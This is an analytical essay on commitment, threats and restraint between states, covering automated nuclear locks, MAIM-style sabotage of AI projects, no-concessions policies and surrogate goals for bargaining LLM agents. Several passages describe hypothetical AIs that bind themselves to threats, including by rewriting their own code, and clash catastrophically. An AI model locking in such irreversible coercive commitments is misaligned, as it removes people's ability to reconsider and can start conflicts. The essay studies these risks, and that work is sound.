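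Something like this happened at the end of the Cold War, when President George H. W. Bush announced on September 27, 1991, that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Going first gave Bush no hold over Gorbachev, who lost nothing by waiting. No machine enforced these pledges, and neither side had agreed to inspections.

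DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems, which helps to explain why states may race to commit to threats but not to restraint. In a collective action problem, everyone prefers the same outcome to the one they are heading for, and they need a way to get there together. In a bargaining problem, they want different outcomes, and each may try to force its own on the others. He considers commitment races a danger of bargaining problems, because the ability to commit can make those problems worse. States mostly use threats in bargaining, while mutual restraint is often a collective action problem.

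Some researchers think the race to build superintelligence has the payoffs in the table above. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that because superintelligence is so dangerous, states would rather cooperate than race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium. If these papers are right, a government could safely bind itself first, provided its rival saw the danger the same way.

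### When striking a restrained rival pays

The rival might not see it that way. Suppose a state gets 5 instead of 3 by striking a restrained opponent, and the other payoffs stay the same. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by striking, whatever the other does. If A locks its weapons unconditionally, B strikes and gets 5, and A gets 0. A would have gotten 1 by keeping its weapons free.

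If B locked its weapons first, A could get 5. So each waits for the other, and the danger is that both bind themselves too late or never, the reverse of a commitment race. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the "Endless Shrimp" deal at Red Lobster, an American restaurant chain, as an example of a generous commitment that others exploited. Some people blamed the deal for the chain's bankruptcy.

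Whether a state would prefer mutual restraint depends partly on whether its rival could hit back. A state that attacked a rival armed with submarine-launched missiles would suffer badly in return, so it would probably prefer mutual restraint. A state that gained complete dominance through AI might suffer very little. If AI could confer that much power, states would probably hesitate to commit to restraint, even though that is when their rivals would most want them to.

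*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the standard solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does. If A's weapons stay locked only while B refrains, B can no longer get 5 by attacking while A holds back. B must choose between mutual restraint, worth 4, and mutual attack, worth 1, so it chooses restraint. A also gets 4, the same as if B had made the commitment, so A neither gains nor loses by going first.

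If A's weapons unlock only when B attacks, they may unlock too late, because a successful first strike could destroy them. It would be safer for A's weapons to stay locked only while inspectors confirm that B's are locked too. This rule would require all the inspection that makes restraint hard to prove, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones.

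The designers would also have to avoid a standoff in which each side's commitment takes effect only after the other's has. They can let commitments accumulate before any of them takes effect. Some American states have joined a compact to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined. A state that signs early doesn't have to do anything until then, so it takes no risk by going first. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement, in which AI agents that develop AI could commit not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same.

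A state that commits to restraint only for as long as its rival does is also warning the rival not to abandon its own commitment. Whether such a rule is restraint or a threat depends on what the state would have done without it.

### Competing over the terms

States can also have a reason to race over restraint, because they may agree that they want it but disagree about the terms. A no-first-use system needs rules about which weapons it covers, whose sensors certify an explosion and what happens when those sensors fail. With AI, the leading state would like a pledge not to threaten others, while a lagging state would rather have a balance of power.

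Suppose A's preferred terms are worth 5 to A and 3 to B, and B's preferred terms are worth 3 to A and 5 to B. If both stay flexible, they compromise at 4 each, and without a deal each gets 1. If A binds itself to accept restraint only on its own terms, B does better to accept them and get 3 than to refuse and get 1. If both bind themselves, there is no deal. The two sides are back in a game of Chicken. If neither can see the other's choice, the equilibrium is for each to insist on its own terms one time in three. They then fail to agree one time in nine, even though both prefer either set of terms to no deal.

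A state can use a pledge of restraint to bargain only if it refuses to restrain itself on any other terms. If it locks its weapons unconditionally, it has nothing left to withhold, so the other side has no reason to accept its terms. The pledge's conditions therefore give the state bargaining power as well as protecting it from exploitation.

Going first can be useful without putting pressure on others. When a large company chooses a technical standard, for example, everyone else knows what to expect. A major power might similarly set the standard for no-first-use locks by publishing a working design. Rivals might adopt it because developing their own would take years, and the design would reflect the major power's preferences.

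The rules for adopting a treaty also matter. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies negotiators who can each declare that they will reject any proposal below a certain share, with some chance that the declaration binds them. The model always has an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains when a deal needs everyone's consent, but it has none under any majority rule, even a demanding one. A plausible reason is that a majority can leave out a party that has committed to an extravagant demand. A restraint agreement could take effect among only the states that accept it, but it could not leave out a nuclear power whose weapons were the reason for the agreement.

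### Being forced to promise

Once a state can bind itself reliably, others may try to force it into commitments that go against its interests. A state whose promises nobody believes is partly protected, because others gain little by extorting a promise they don't expect it to keep.

Suppose A would gain 10 if B could never use its missiles against A, and would lose 3 in risk and ill will by threatening B. If B can only promise, and A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B would keep its word, the promise is worth 2 to A, so A doesn't make the threat. If B has a lock that A is 90 percent sure of, closing it is worth 9 to A, so the threat becomes worthwhile and B is worse off than it would have been without the lock.

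Schelling wrote in his 1956 essay that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength." His examples are mostly of people who cannot concede, such as a negotiator whose instructions nobody can change in time. A government that cannot make a permanent promise has a similar advantage, because it can truthfully tell an enemy who demands one that it has no way to make it.

Automated restraint systems would also make compellence easier. A state that forces another to disarm usually has to check that it has done so, and then worry that it will rearm. If the victim has to bind itself with a system that inspectors can examine, its compliance is visible and lasting. A state could use an automated threat to demand an automated promise, and neither side's leaders could then easily reconsider.

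A state could protect itself by building only locks that work in pairs, so that its own weapons stay locked only while its rival's do. It could then refuse a demand to disarm alone, because its system would have no way to do so. A rival could still demand that it build a different system, but that would take time, and the delay would give others a chance to intervene. Requiring the legislature to approve any new lock would add to the delay, much as Schelling's negotiator benefits when Congress has gone home and cannot change the law. The drawback is that a state in a crisis could not use the lock quickly to calm a frightened rival.

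Leskelä notes that the ability to commit can stabilize agreements but also makes threats more efficient. Coerced restraint relies on commitment twice, once to make the threat believable and once to make the victim's surrender permanent.

### Would capable governments avoid such races?

Some people think that sufficiently capable agents would never enter a commitment race. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent AIs (ASI) would have plenty of time to think, because the only real deadline comes when one side looks at the other's commitment. Each could work out a sensible demand before looking and, expecting the other to do the same, settle on about half of what is in dispute.

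The post also suggests a way to limit the damage when both sides demand slightly too much. Instead of fighting, each side destroys a little of what the other takes beyond its fair share, and a little more to make up for being punished itself. If both demand 51 percent under the post's rule, each ends up with 47 percent. Together they lose 6 percent of the total, which is far better than a war.

Its author later found what may be a fatal flaw. Suppose you make an exception and yield to any rival that committed itself before it could have known you would. Yielding saves you a fight, and it cannot have encouraged the rival, which didn't know about the exception. But if the exception is sensible, committing early and blindly gives a state an advantage, and the race starts again. The author thinks the method might still keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

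Another proposal is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones with a probability that rises with how unfair they are. If half is fair and a rival demands 60 percent, you accept with a probability just under five in six. The rival then gets less than 50 percent on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. DiGiovanni replies that this works only if the rival adjusts its demand to your policy. The rival may refuse to do so for the same reason you don't adjust your policy to its demand, which is to avoid being exploited. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because extreme demands are riskier than fair ones, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

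Agents may also disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punish bullies severely, after little thought about what bullying is. Each counts any demand above a fair share as bullying, but they calculate the fair share differently. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war. Governments disagree about fairness far more than these AIs do. If two countries claimed some of the same land and both automated a rule that treats any violation of their rightful territory as aggression, the result would be a disaster.

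*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) describes an experiment in which people receiving an offer could commit beforehand to rejecting low ones. They did so, but less than theory predicts, and they demanded less than people making offers in an equivalent position. This is some evidence for the sceptics, though dividing a sum in an experiment is very different from a military crisis, and a government's advisers might lead it to act more as the theory predicts.

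Kokotajlo also considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that they are more common where no authority keeps order, as between states. He adds that people can't easily bind themselves to terrible actions, whereas an AI could do so by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't really commit to it.

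How quickly states can commit themselves may matter more than how intelligent their leaders are. The Soviet Union needed years to build and test Perimeter, with its bunkers and command rockets. A rival that detected such a project would have time to protest, negotiate or start its own. If a state could turn an existing launch system into an automated threat by changing its software, it could bind itself in a day, and its rivals might do the same before any of them learned what the others had done.

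## Telling conditional restraint from a threat: the choice of baseline

A state that holds back only as long as its rival does combines a pledge and a threat in one rule. The rival may be willing to accept a fair offer but not to reward a threat, yet it can be hard for the rival to tell which it has received.

Suppose a government fears a neighbor's missile program. It could announce, "We will not strike if you stop," which sounds like a pledge of restraint, or "We will strike unless you stop," which sounds like an ultimatum. Taken literally, the pledge covers only what happens if the neighbor stops, and the ultimatum only what happens if it carries on. But a machine carrying out the policy needs an instruction for both cases, and a programmer working from either sentence would probably write the same code, which strikes if the missile program is running and holds fire if it has stopped.

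Whether this rule is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the outcome the neighbor compares it with. The rule is a threat if the government would otherwise have left the neighbor alone, and an offer if the government would have bombed the neighbor anyway, since the rule then gives the neighbor a way to avoid being bombed. Two states that each refuse to give in to threats may therefore clash if they use different baselines. International law has its own standard for what counts as a threat of force.

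### What usually happens and what ought to happen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that threats and offers have the same logical form: "I will do C if and only if you do A." "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a lifesaving drug. To tell threats from offers, one compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, which is what would normally happen. A robber's victim who keeps her wallet gets hurt, but normally she could keep it and walk on, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer who keeps his money gets no vacation, but nobody would normally give him a free one, so the agent is making an offer.

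Most of the modern debate starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Roughly, he held that A coerces B if A wants to prevent B from doing something, announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than refraining, and convinces B that A means it, and B then refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence. By this definition a threat that fails is only attempted coercion, so a state whose automated threat fails to deter an invasion has not coerced the invader.

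Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events," which he saw was ambiguous. In one of his examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. If "expected" means what usually happens, the slave would be beaten, so the proposal is an offer. If it means what ought to happen, the owner should not beat him at all, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

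Under Nozick's rule, the baseline can also be the usual course of events. In another of his cases, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict says he will now supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this is also a threat.

Both the baseline and the preference rule have drawn objections. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Harry Frankfurt's point that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the two baselines disagree. But if they always matter, an electricity company coerces customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity. Gorr accepted some odd results of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia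 of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he would say that Smith coerces Jones if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to stop for a fee.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, uses what ought to happen as the baseline. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could perhaps reasonably refuse to commit a murder.

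Wertheimer's account handles the slave case easily, since nobody has a right to beat him, however often he has been beaten. It has more trouble with law enforcement. A state that threatens thieves with prison does not violate their rights, so by this test it is not coercing them, but most people would say it is coercing them, and rightly. The account is also hard to apply between states, because governments disagree about what they owe each other. Two countries that claim the same island would each see the other's offer to leave it alone for a price as a threat.

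Wertheimer also thought that different baselines can be useful for different questions. One needs to know what a rival expected to happen to predict whether a proposal will frighten it, and what the rival was entitled to in order to decide whether it has a right to complain.

### Would the sender do it anyway?

Game theorists often set morality aside and ask whether the sender would carry out the act even if the other side could not react to it. A gangster gains nothing by burning down a shop unless the fire makes someone pay, so "pay or I'll burn it down" is a threat. A baker withholds bread from people who don't pay because he would rather sell it to someone else, so he is only trading.

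For a military strike, the result of the test depends on how likely the attacker thinks it is to be attacked. Suppose a state would lose 20 by striking a neighbor's missile base, and 60 if the neighbor ever used the missiles against it. Even if nothing it said could influence the neighbor, the state would strike if it thought the chance of the missiles being used against it was more than one in three. At 50 percent, a strike avoids an expected loss of 30 at a loss of 20, so the state's announcement is a warning. At 10 percent, a strike avoids an expected loss of only 6, so the state would strike only to back up its announcement, which makes the announcement a threat. The neighbor cannot see the state's estimate, and a state that wants to look defensive will exaggerate it.

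*extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives other difficult cases. A negotiator says that he is not threatening anyone, but needs a concession to hold back his army, which would otherwise attack. If the army really would attack, he passes the test. A photographer who sells a couple the pictures of their affair is a blackmailer, but the case is less clear if they only happened to be in the background of a picture he was taking anyway. Two people, one with all the water and one with all the food, will both die if they do not trade. It is hard to treat their deaths as the baseline, because neither of them would let that happen.

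A comment on a similar post, *duller blackmail definitions*, distinguishes blackmail from ordinary trade by its effect on later dealings. Paying a blackmailer changes what others expect to get from the payer, while buying bread usually does not. A government could apply this test without guessing at the sender's motives.

The negotiator's case suggests that the sender should not count its own earlier actions as part of the baseline. The philosopher David Zimmerman made a similar argument about an employer who offers a destitute man on an island work at starvation wages. The man is better off with the job than without it, so this looks like an offer. But if the employer has also been stopping him from building a boat, Zimmerman would compare the job with the life he could have had on the mainland. Similarly, a government that massed an army on the border cannot count the likely invasion as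 part of the baseline.

### One proposal, four baselines

Suppose country A has bombed a uranium enrichment plant in country B every month for two years, and B keeps repairing it. The UN Security Council has authorized the bombing until the plant closes, but A's parliament has voted to end it in December. In November, A's government switches on an automated system that nobody can override. It announces that the system will spare the plant in any month when inspectors confirm that the plant is shut, and will bomb it in every other month.

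B likes being bombed less than it likes closing the plant, so the question is how the bombing compares with each baseline:

| Baseline | What B would face if it kept the plant running | Verdict | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (how things stand in November) | Bombing every month | Offer | A had never bombed the plant |
| Expected future (what would happen without the proposal) | No bombing after December | Threat | Parliament had voted to continue |
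| Legal entitlement | Lawful bombing until the plant closes | Offer | The Security Council had not authorized force |
| No interaction (A leaves B alone) | No bombing | Threat | A third country was bombing the plant, and A was offering to stop it |

A can call its system restraint and B can call it a threat, with two baselines supporting each description. Nozick's rule would favor B, because B prefers the baselines without bombs. Wertheimer's account would favor A if the Security Council's decision determines what B ought to tolerate. The game theorists' test probably favors B as well. A's parliament had decided that the bombing was no longer worthwhile, so the main reason to continue is to make B close the plant.

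The no-interaction baseline resembles a definition in a comment on the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, which takes "do nothing" as the default and calls a proposal blackmail if it leaves the recipient only options worse than that default. B's situation fits this definition, because B can either lose its plant or have it bombed. But neighboring countries rarely leave each other alone. If B was enriching uranium for bombs to aim at A, A would say that B had started the interaction.

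### The threat to sabotage a bid for AI dominance

Governments and analysts already face this kind of dispute over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a regime they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The rivals might start with covert operations that spoil a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls a similar regime "Threat of Sabotage," suggests that the threat alone might lead states to police themselves.

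Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called this threat "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the description "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotage is an attempt to keep some balance of power.

They also use the expected future as a baseline. They argue that states would try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project anyway, because no state could trust a rival with the result. Their proposals include inspections, agreed steps of escalation and talks about red lines, all meant to make these attacks more orderly and predictable. If the baseline is unannounced sabotage, a state that attacks only in announced circumstances is showing restraint.

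Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, use the status quo as the baseline instead. They note that people now see training AI as a normal and legitimate activity, but see firing missiles at data centers as "beyond the pale." They add that an American government that negotiated under such a threat might appear to be giving in to blackmail.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, disputes the forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and sees no sign so far that Washington or Beijing fears a sudden defeat. He therefore regards MAIM as a threat of preventive war. He also argues that it inverts nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on constant readiness to strike first. He proposes instead that the United States and China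 formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress.

The legal baseline currently favors the critics, since no treaty forbids states from building superintelligence. That would change if states adopted something like the draft treaty described earlier, whose parties promise not to build it. A party that secretly built it could no longer claim a right to do so, although that would not settle whether other states could lawfully attack its data centers.

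MAIM does better on the game theorists' test than nuclear retaliation. A state gains nothing by retaliating after a nuclear attack, but a state that sabotages a dangerous project removes the danger. A sufficiently frightened state would sabotage the project even if the rival could not react. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference, saying that MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

They also expect that deterrence could pressure reluctant states into accepting inspections, but it is less clear whether this pressure would be a threat or conditional restraint. If a state sabotaged a project it thought harmless, merely because the owner had turned inspectors away, it would be carrying out a threat. But the refusal might also convince the state that the project was dangerous.

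Hendrycks and Khoja quote another difficulty raised by Rehman and colleagues. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or suffers sabotage, so it has little reason to stop on its own. In Nozick's terms, the sabotage would barely make continuing less attractive than giving up. It would then act more as a physical barrier than as a punishment, and Nozick did not count direct force as coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if the rival pressed on, because the rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its project.

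The claim of self-defense is most convincing late in such a race, when a project is close to giving its owner a decisive advantage and a rival would attack it whatever the owner said. The claim is much weaker when the target is an ordinary training run, because the state would then mainly be using the threat of sabotage to bargain.

### Writing the baseline into the trigger

Governments can leave this dispute unsettled as long as people decide when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. If a machine decides instead, the red line must be a number that sensors can monitor. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a red line that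 can be monitored as one of the conditions for successful deterrence.

Suppose a state automated its threat, with a cyberattack that starts when a rival's computing power for AI passes a threshold. The rival has 100 units today, and everyone expects it to double them every year. The programmer might set the threshold in any of these ways:

- **At 50 percent above today's level.** The rival reaches 150 units in about seven months simply by doing what everyone expected, and the attack begins.
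- **At 50 percent above the forecast.** A rival that keeps to the forecast never triggers an attack, although it will have 800 units in three years.
- **At a treaty limit of 400 units.** The attack begins after two years, provided that the rival ever accepted the limit.
- **At 50 percent above the state's own computing power.** If the state also has 100 units and its own program stalls, the rival's ordinary growth triggers an attack after seven months.

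A state cannot program the no-interaction baseline into a machine, because no sensor can measure what the rival would have done if left alone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States or China might mistake normal activity for a threat and respond with needless sabotage. If the response is automated, the programmer decides in advance what counts as normal, and the rival may learn of that decision only when the attack begins.

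A machine can also make a threat look like an offer. Once a state has switched on a system that will attack a rival's data centers next year, the attack is part of the expected future. If the state could still switch the system off, it could offer to do so in return for a concession and point out that the rival would be better off accepting. Its position would be much like that of the negotiator with the army.

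The game theorists' test exposes this only if one applies it to the people who built the machine, and asks whether they would have built it if the rival could not react. Applying it to the machine does not expose this, because the machine will attack whatever the rival does. Zimmerman's argument leads to the same conclusion, since the fair comparison is with a world in which the state had not built the machine.

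### How baselines drift

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, with governments becoming more accepting of sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. If they are right, a threat to sabotage an AI project might one day look like routine enforcement. Sabotage can also change the status quo directly. After several years of minor cyberattacks on its data centers, a state would be in the slave's position, and its attacker could present a month without attacks as a favor.

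The action a threat commits a state to can also change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence of this kind because it would slow both sides down, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of ballistic attack. A government might write a rule promising to "stop" a forbidden project when a computer virus would be enough, and ten years later the same rule might require missiles.

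A fixed threshold does not adjust for any of these changes, and rivals would probably reach it sooner than its designer intended. The designer could instead let the machine update its baseline, for instance by attacking only when the rival's computing power is 50 percent above its average for the past 12 months. But a rival whose computing power grew steadily by 2.3 times a year would never trigger an attack, because it would always be about 47 percent above that average. After five years it would have 64 times as much computing power as it started with. A rival that had not grown for a year and then doubled its computing power in a month would trigger an attack immediately, although it would pose far less danger.

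Rivals could agree to review the threshold every year and let the rule lapse if they could not agree on a new one. But as power shifted, the state pulling ahead would ask for a higher threshold, and the state falling behind would have reason to refuse and keep the old one for as long as it could.

A no-first-use lock is much less exposed to this problem. It only permits retaliation, so it adds no punishment beyond those a rival already faces. Its trigger is a nuclear explosion, which does not become more or less normal as one side grows stronger.

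## Committing never to give in to coercion

A state can decide in advance never to reward a threat, whichever baseline it uses to recognize one. Governments already say that they don't negotiate with terrorists, and a machine could enforce that policy, for example by controlling a treasury's payments and blocking any ransom.

### How a known refusal can prevent a threat

Suppose an extortionist, such as a hostile government or a criminal gang, has an automated system that will shut down a country's power grid unless the country meets a demand.

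| What happens | Extortionist | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the country gives in | 10 | −10 |
| Threat, the country refuses, and the system attacks | −5 | −200 |

An ordinary government would rather lose 10 than 200, so it gives in. The extortionist foresees this and makes the threat. But if the government cannot give in, and the extortionist knows it, the extortionist can only lose 5 by making a threat. The extortionist does better to leave the country alone, so the country loses nothing.

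The defense works only under three conditions:

- The extortionist has to learn of the rule before it binds itself. In a commitment race, it may already have switched on its own system by the time it finds out.
- It has to respond to incentives. A fanatic may attack whatever it costs him.
- It must not profit from carrying out the threat. A state preparing to invade might want the grid down anyway.

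If someone attacks despite the rule, the country loses 200 instead of the 10 it would lose by giving in. When giving in would settle the matter, the rule is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack is below 5 percent. If the country would face nine more demands of the same size after giving in, it would lose 100 in total, and the rule is worthwhile as long as the chance of attack is below 50 percent.

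### What an extortionist with AI could threaten

An extortionist could use AI to break into government networks and threaten to publish tax records or shut down hospitals. The extortionist could also gain access to water or power systems and threaten to use that access later. PYMNTS's *Governments Weigh Ransomware Payment Bans as Hackers Grow Bolder* quotes a director at Fortinet who blames AI hacking tools for a rise in confirmed ransomware victims from 1,600 in 2024 to 7,831 in 2025. Fortinet sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the claim.

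Some extortion would need no hacking. If a country ran its courts and tax offices on a foreign company's AI, the company's government could threaten to cut off the service. A second supplier would probably be a better defense than a rule against giving in, because it would reduce the loss from a cutoff whether or not a threat came first.

A machine can also block some concessions more easily than others. It can withhold money, but if an extortionist wants a government to lift a tariff or withdraw its troops, leaders could comply and say they had other reasons.

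### What hostage-takers do when governments refuse

The American policy of refusing concessions to terrorist kidnappers dates from March 1973. The group Black September had seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Richard Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the kidnappers murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* how Nixon's answer to one question became general policy.

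Jenkins, who has studied the subject at the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, gives three reasons why kidnappers might ignore the policy. They may not know about it. They may not believe it, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Or they may not care, because they can get publicity from the kidnapping or a ransom from the victim's family, whom the policy does not bind.

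Researchers disagree about whether the policy works. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that concessions to kidnappers between 2001 and 2013 encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. They conclude that the United States and Britain spared their citizens such an increase by refusing to make concessions. But a 2015 West Point study that Jenkins summarizes found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also finds no clear evidence that the policy leads kidnappers to target Americans less often.

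Kidnappers took only about eight Americans a year on average between 1970 and 2016. Kidnappers in a war zone may also take whichever foreigners they find. In that case, paying ransoms could encourage kidnapping in general, while a country that refused to pay would do little to protect its own citizens.

Jenkins finds better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, 40 the next year for the German ambassador and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups does more against kidnapping than any policy on concessions.

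Much of the harm from refusing concessions falls on the hostages. The West Point study found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages, though hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference. Governments therefore come under great pressure to make exceptions. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, note that Germany, France and Italy paid millions in ransoms soon after joining the rest of the G8 in a 2013 pledge not to pay terrorists.

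A machine could stop governments from breaking such pledges, which might make kidnappers more likely to believe them. It would do nothing about kidnappers who have never heard of the pledge or who want something other than a concession.

### Banning ransom payments

Some governments have made paying ransoms illegal, as Italy and Colombia did for kidnappings. A law binds victims more firmly than a policy does. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) reports that such bans left families without state support and led fewer of them to report kidnappings. Fewer reports make it harder for a government to catch the kidnappers.

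North Carolina and then Florida banned their public agencies from paying ransomware demands. North Carolina's law covers schools, and officials there say it has no exceptions. Florida's, which took effect in July 2022, leaves schools out. Researchers quoted by GovTech doubt that such bans reduce attacks. One reason may be that attackers have other ways to profit. An expert in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector* points out that they can still sell stolen government data or pass it to a hostile state.

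Britain announced a similar ban on December 3, 2026, covering operators of critical infrastructure and public bodies such as hospitals, schools and councils. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) argues that criminals will not bother with attacks that cannot pay. But the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no reply. The government cites security as its reason for withholding the list, but a ban that attackers don't know applies to a victim can stop the victim from paying without discouraging the attack.

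### Why weak states resist strong ones

States sometimes refuse to give in even without a rule requiring it. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that strong states' demands on much weaker ones often fail because the weaker states are worried about the next demand. A strong state cannot credibly promise to stop at one, so a weak state may fight to show that it is hard to coerce.

The American record suggests that even powerful states often fail to coerce others with threats. In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain finds that American threats meant to force a change succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of the Cold War successes, and without them the earlier figure falls to 27 percent. With only 19 cases in all, neither count is strong evidence,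 and a failed threat does not by itself show that the target was protecting its reputation.

A weak state normally has to suffer a war to earn a reputation for resisting. An automated rule that others could inspect might give it the same benefit before anyone attacked. But the rule could block bargains that would have avoided a war. In Sechser's model, a strong state can win over a target worried about its reputation by asking for less or offering compensation. A rule that rejected every demand backed by force would reject those offers too.

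### Two honest refusers who cannot agree

Some disputes have no obvious aggressor. Suppose states A and B share a river that carries 100 units of water a year. A can use all of it, while B gets whatever A leaves, up to the 50 units its farmland can absorb. If they don't agree on how to divide the water, they wreck each other's dams and both get nothing. Each installs a machine that refuses any unfair division.

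The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

| | A's share | B's share | Product | Fraction of the most each could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | A 50%, B 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 | 2,222 | A 67%, B 67% |

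B can argue for the Nash solution by pointing out that if it had more farmland, everyone would agree on 50 each. Its limited farmland rules out only divisions that would give it more than 50, so there is no reason to abandon the equal one. A can reply that B needs less water than A does, and that a fair division should take this into account.

If A's machine rejects any share below 67 units and B's rejects any share below 50, together they require 117 units from a river that carries 100. The machines deadlock every year, although neither government is bluffing or trying to exploit the other. More information wouldn't help, because the governments already agree on the facts.

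### Refusing only some of the time

B could instead refuse unfair demands only often enough to make them unprofitable, as in the proposal described earlier. It would accept a demand for 67 just under three times in four, so the chance of deadlock would fall from certainty to a little over one in four. If A asked for only 52, B would refuse about 4 percent of the time, so small disagreements about fairness would seldom lead to conflict.

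The same method works against the extortionist in the first example. If the country refuses with probability r, the extortionist's expected gain is 10(1 − r) − 5r, which is negative once r is above two-thirds. So the country can give in nearly a third of the time without making the threat profitable. If someone threatens it anyway, its expected loss is about 137, instead of the 200 it would lose by always refusing.

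The cheaper an attack is, the more often the country must refuse. If an attack cost the extortionist 1 instead of 5, the country would have to refuse more than 91 percent of the time. AI that made attacks cheaper would therefore push a sensible rule back toward never giving in. The country would also have to estimate the extortionist's gains and costs. And it would have to convince the extortionist that the machine chose at random, because a government that wanted to give in could rig the choice and claim it was random.

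### Letting the threat fall on something harmless

Another approach is to reduce the damage done when a threat fails and is carried out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a state or person gives an AI agent to draw threats away from what matters. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

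Suppose the country with the power grid has an agent that gives in to half of all threats. When someone threatens the grid, the country expects to lose 105 (half of 10 plus half of 200). If the extortionist instead threatens to burn 5 units of its own money, the country expects to lose only 5. The extortionist expects to gain 2.5 either way, so the change doesn't hurt it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a policy of never giving in does hurt the extortionist.

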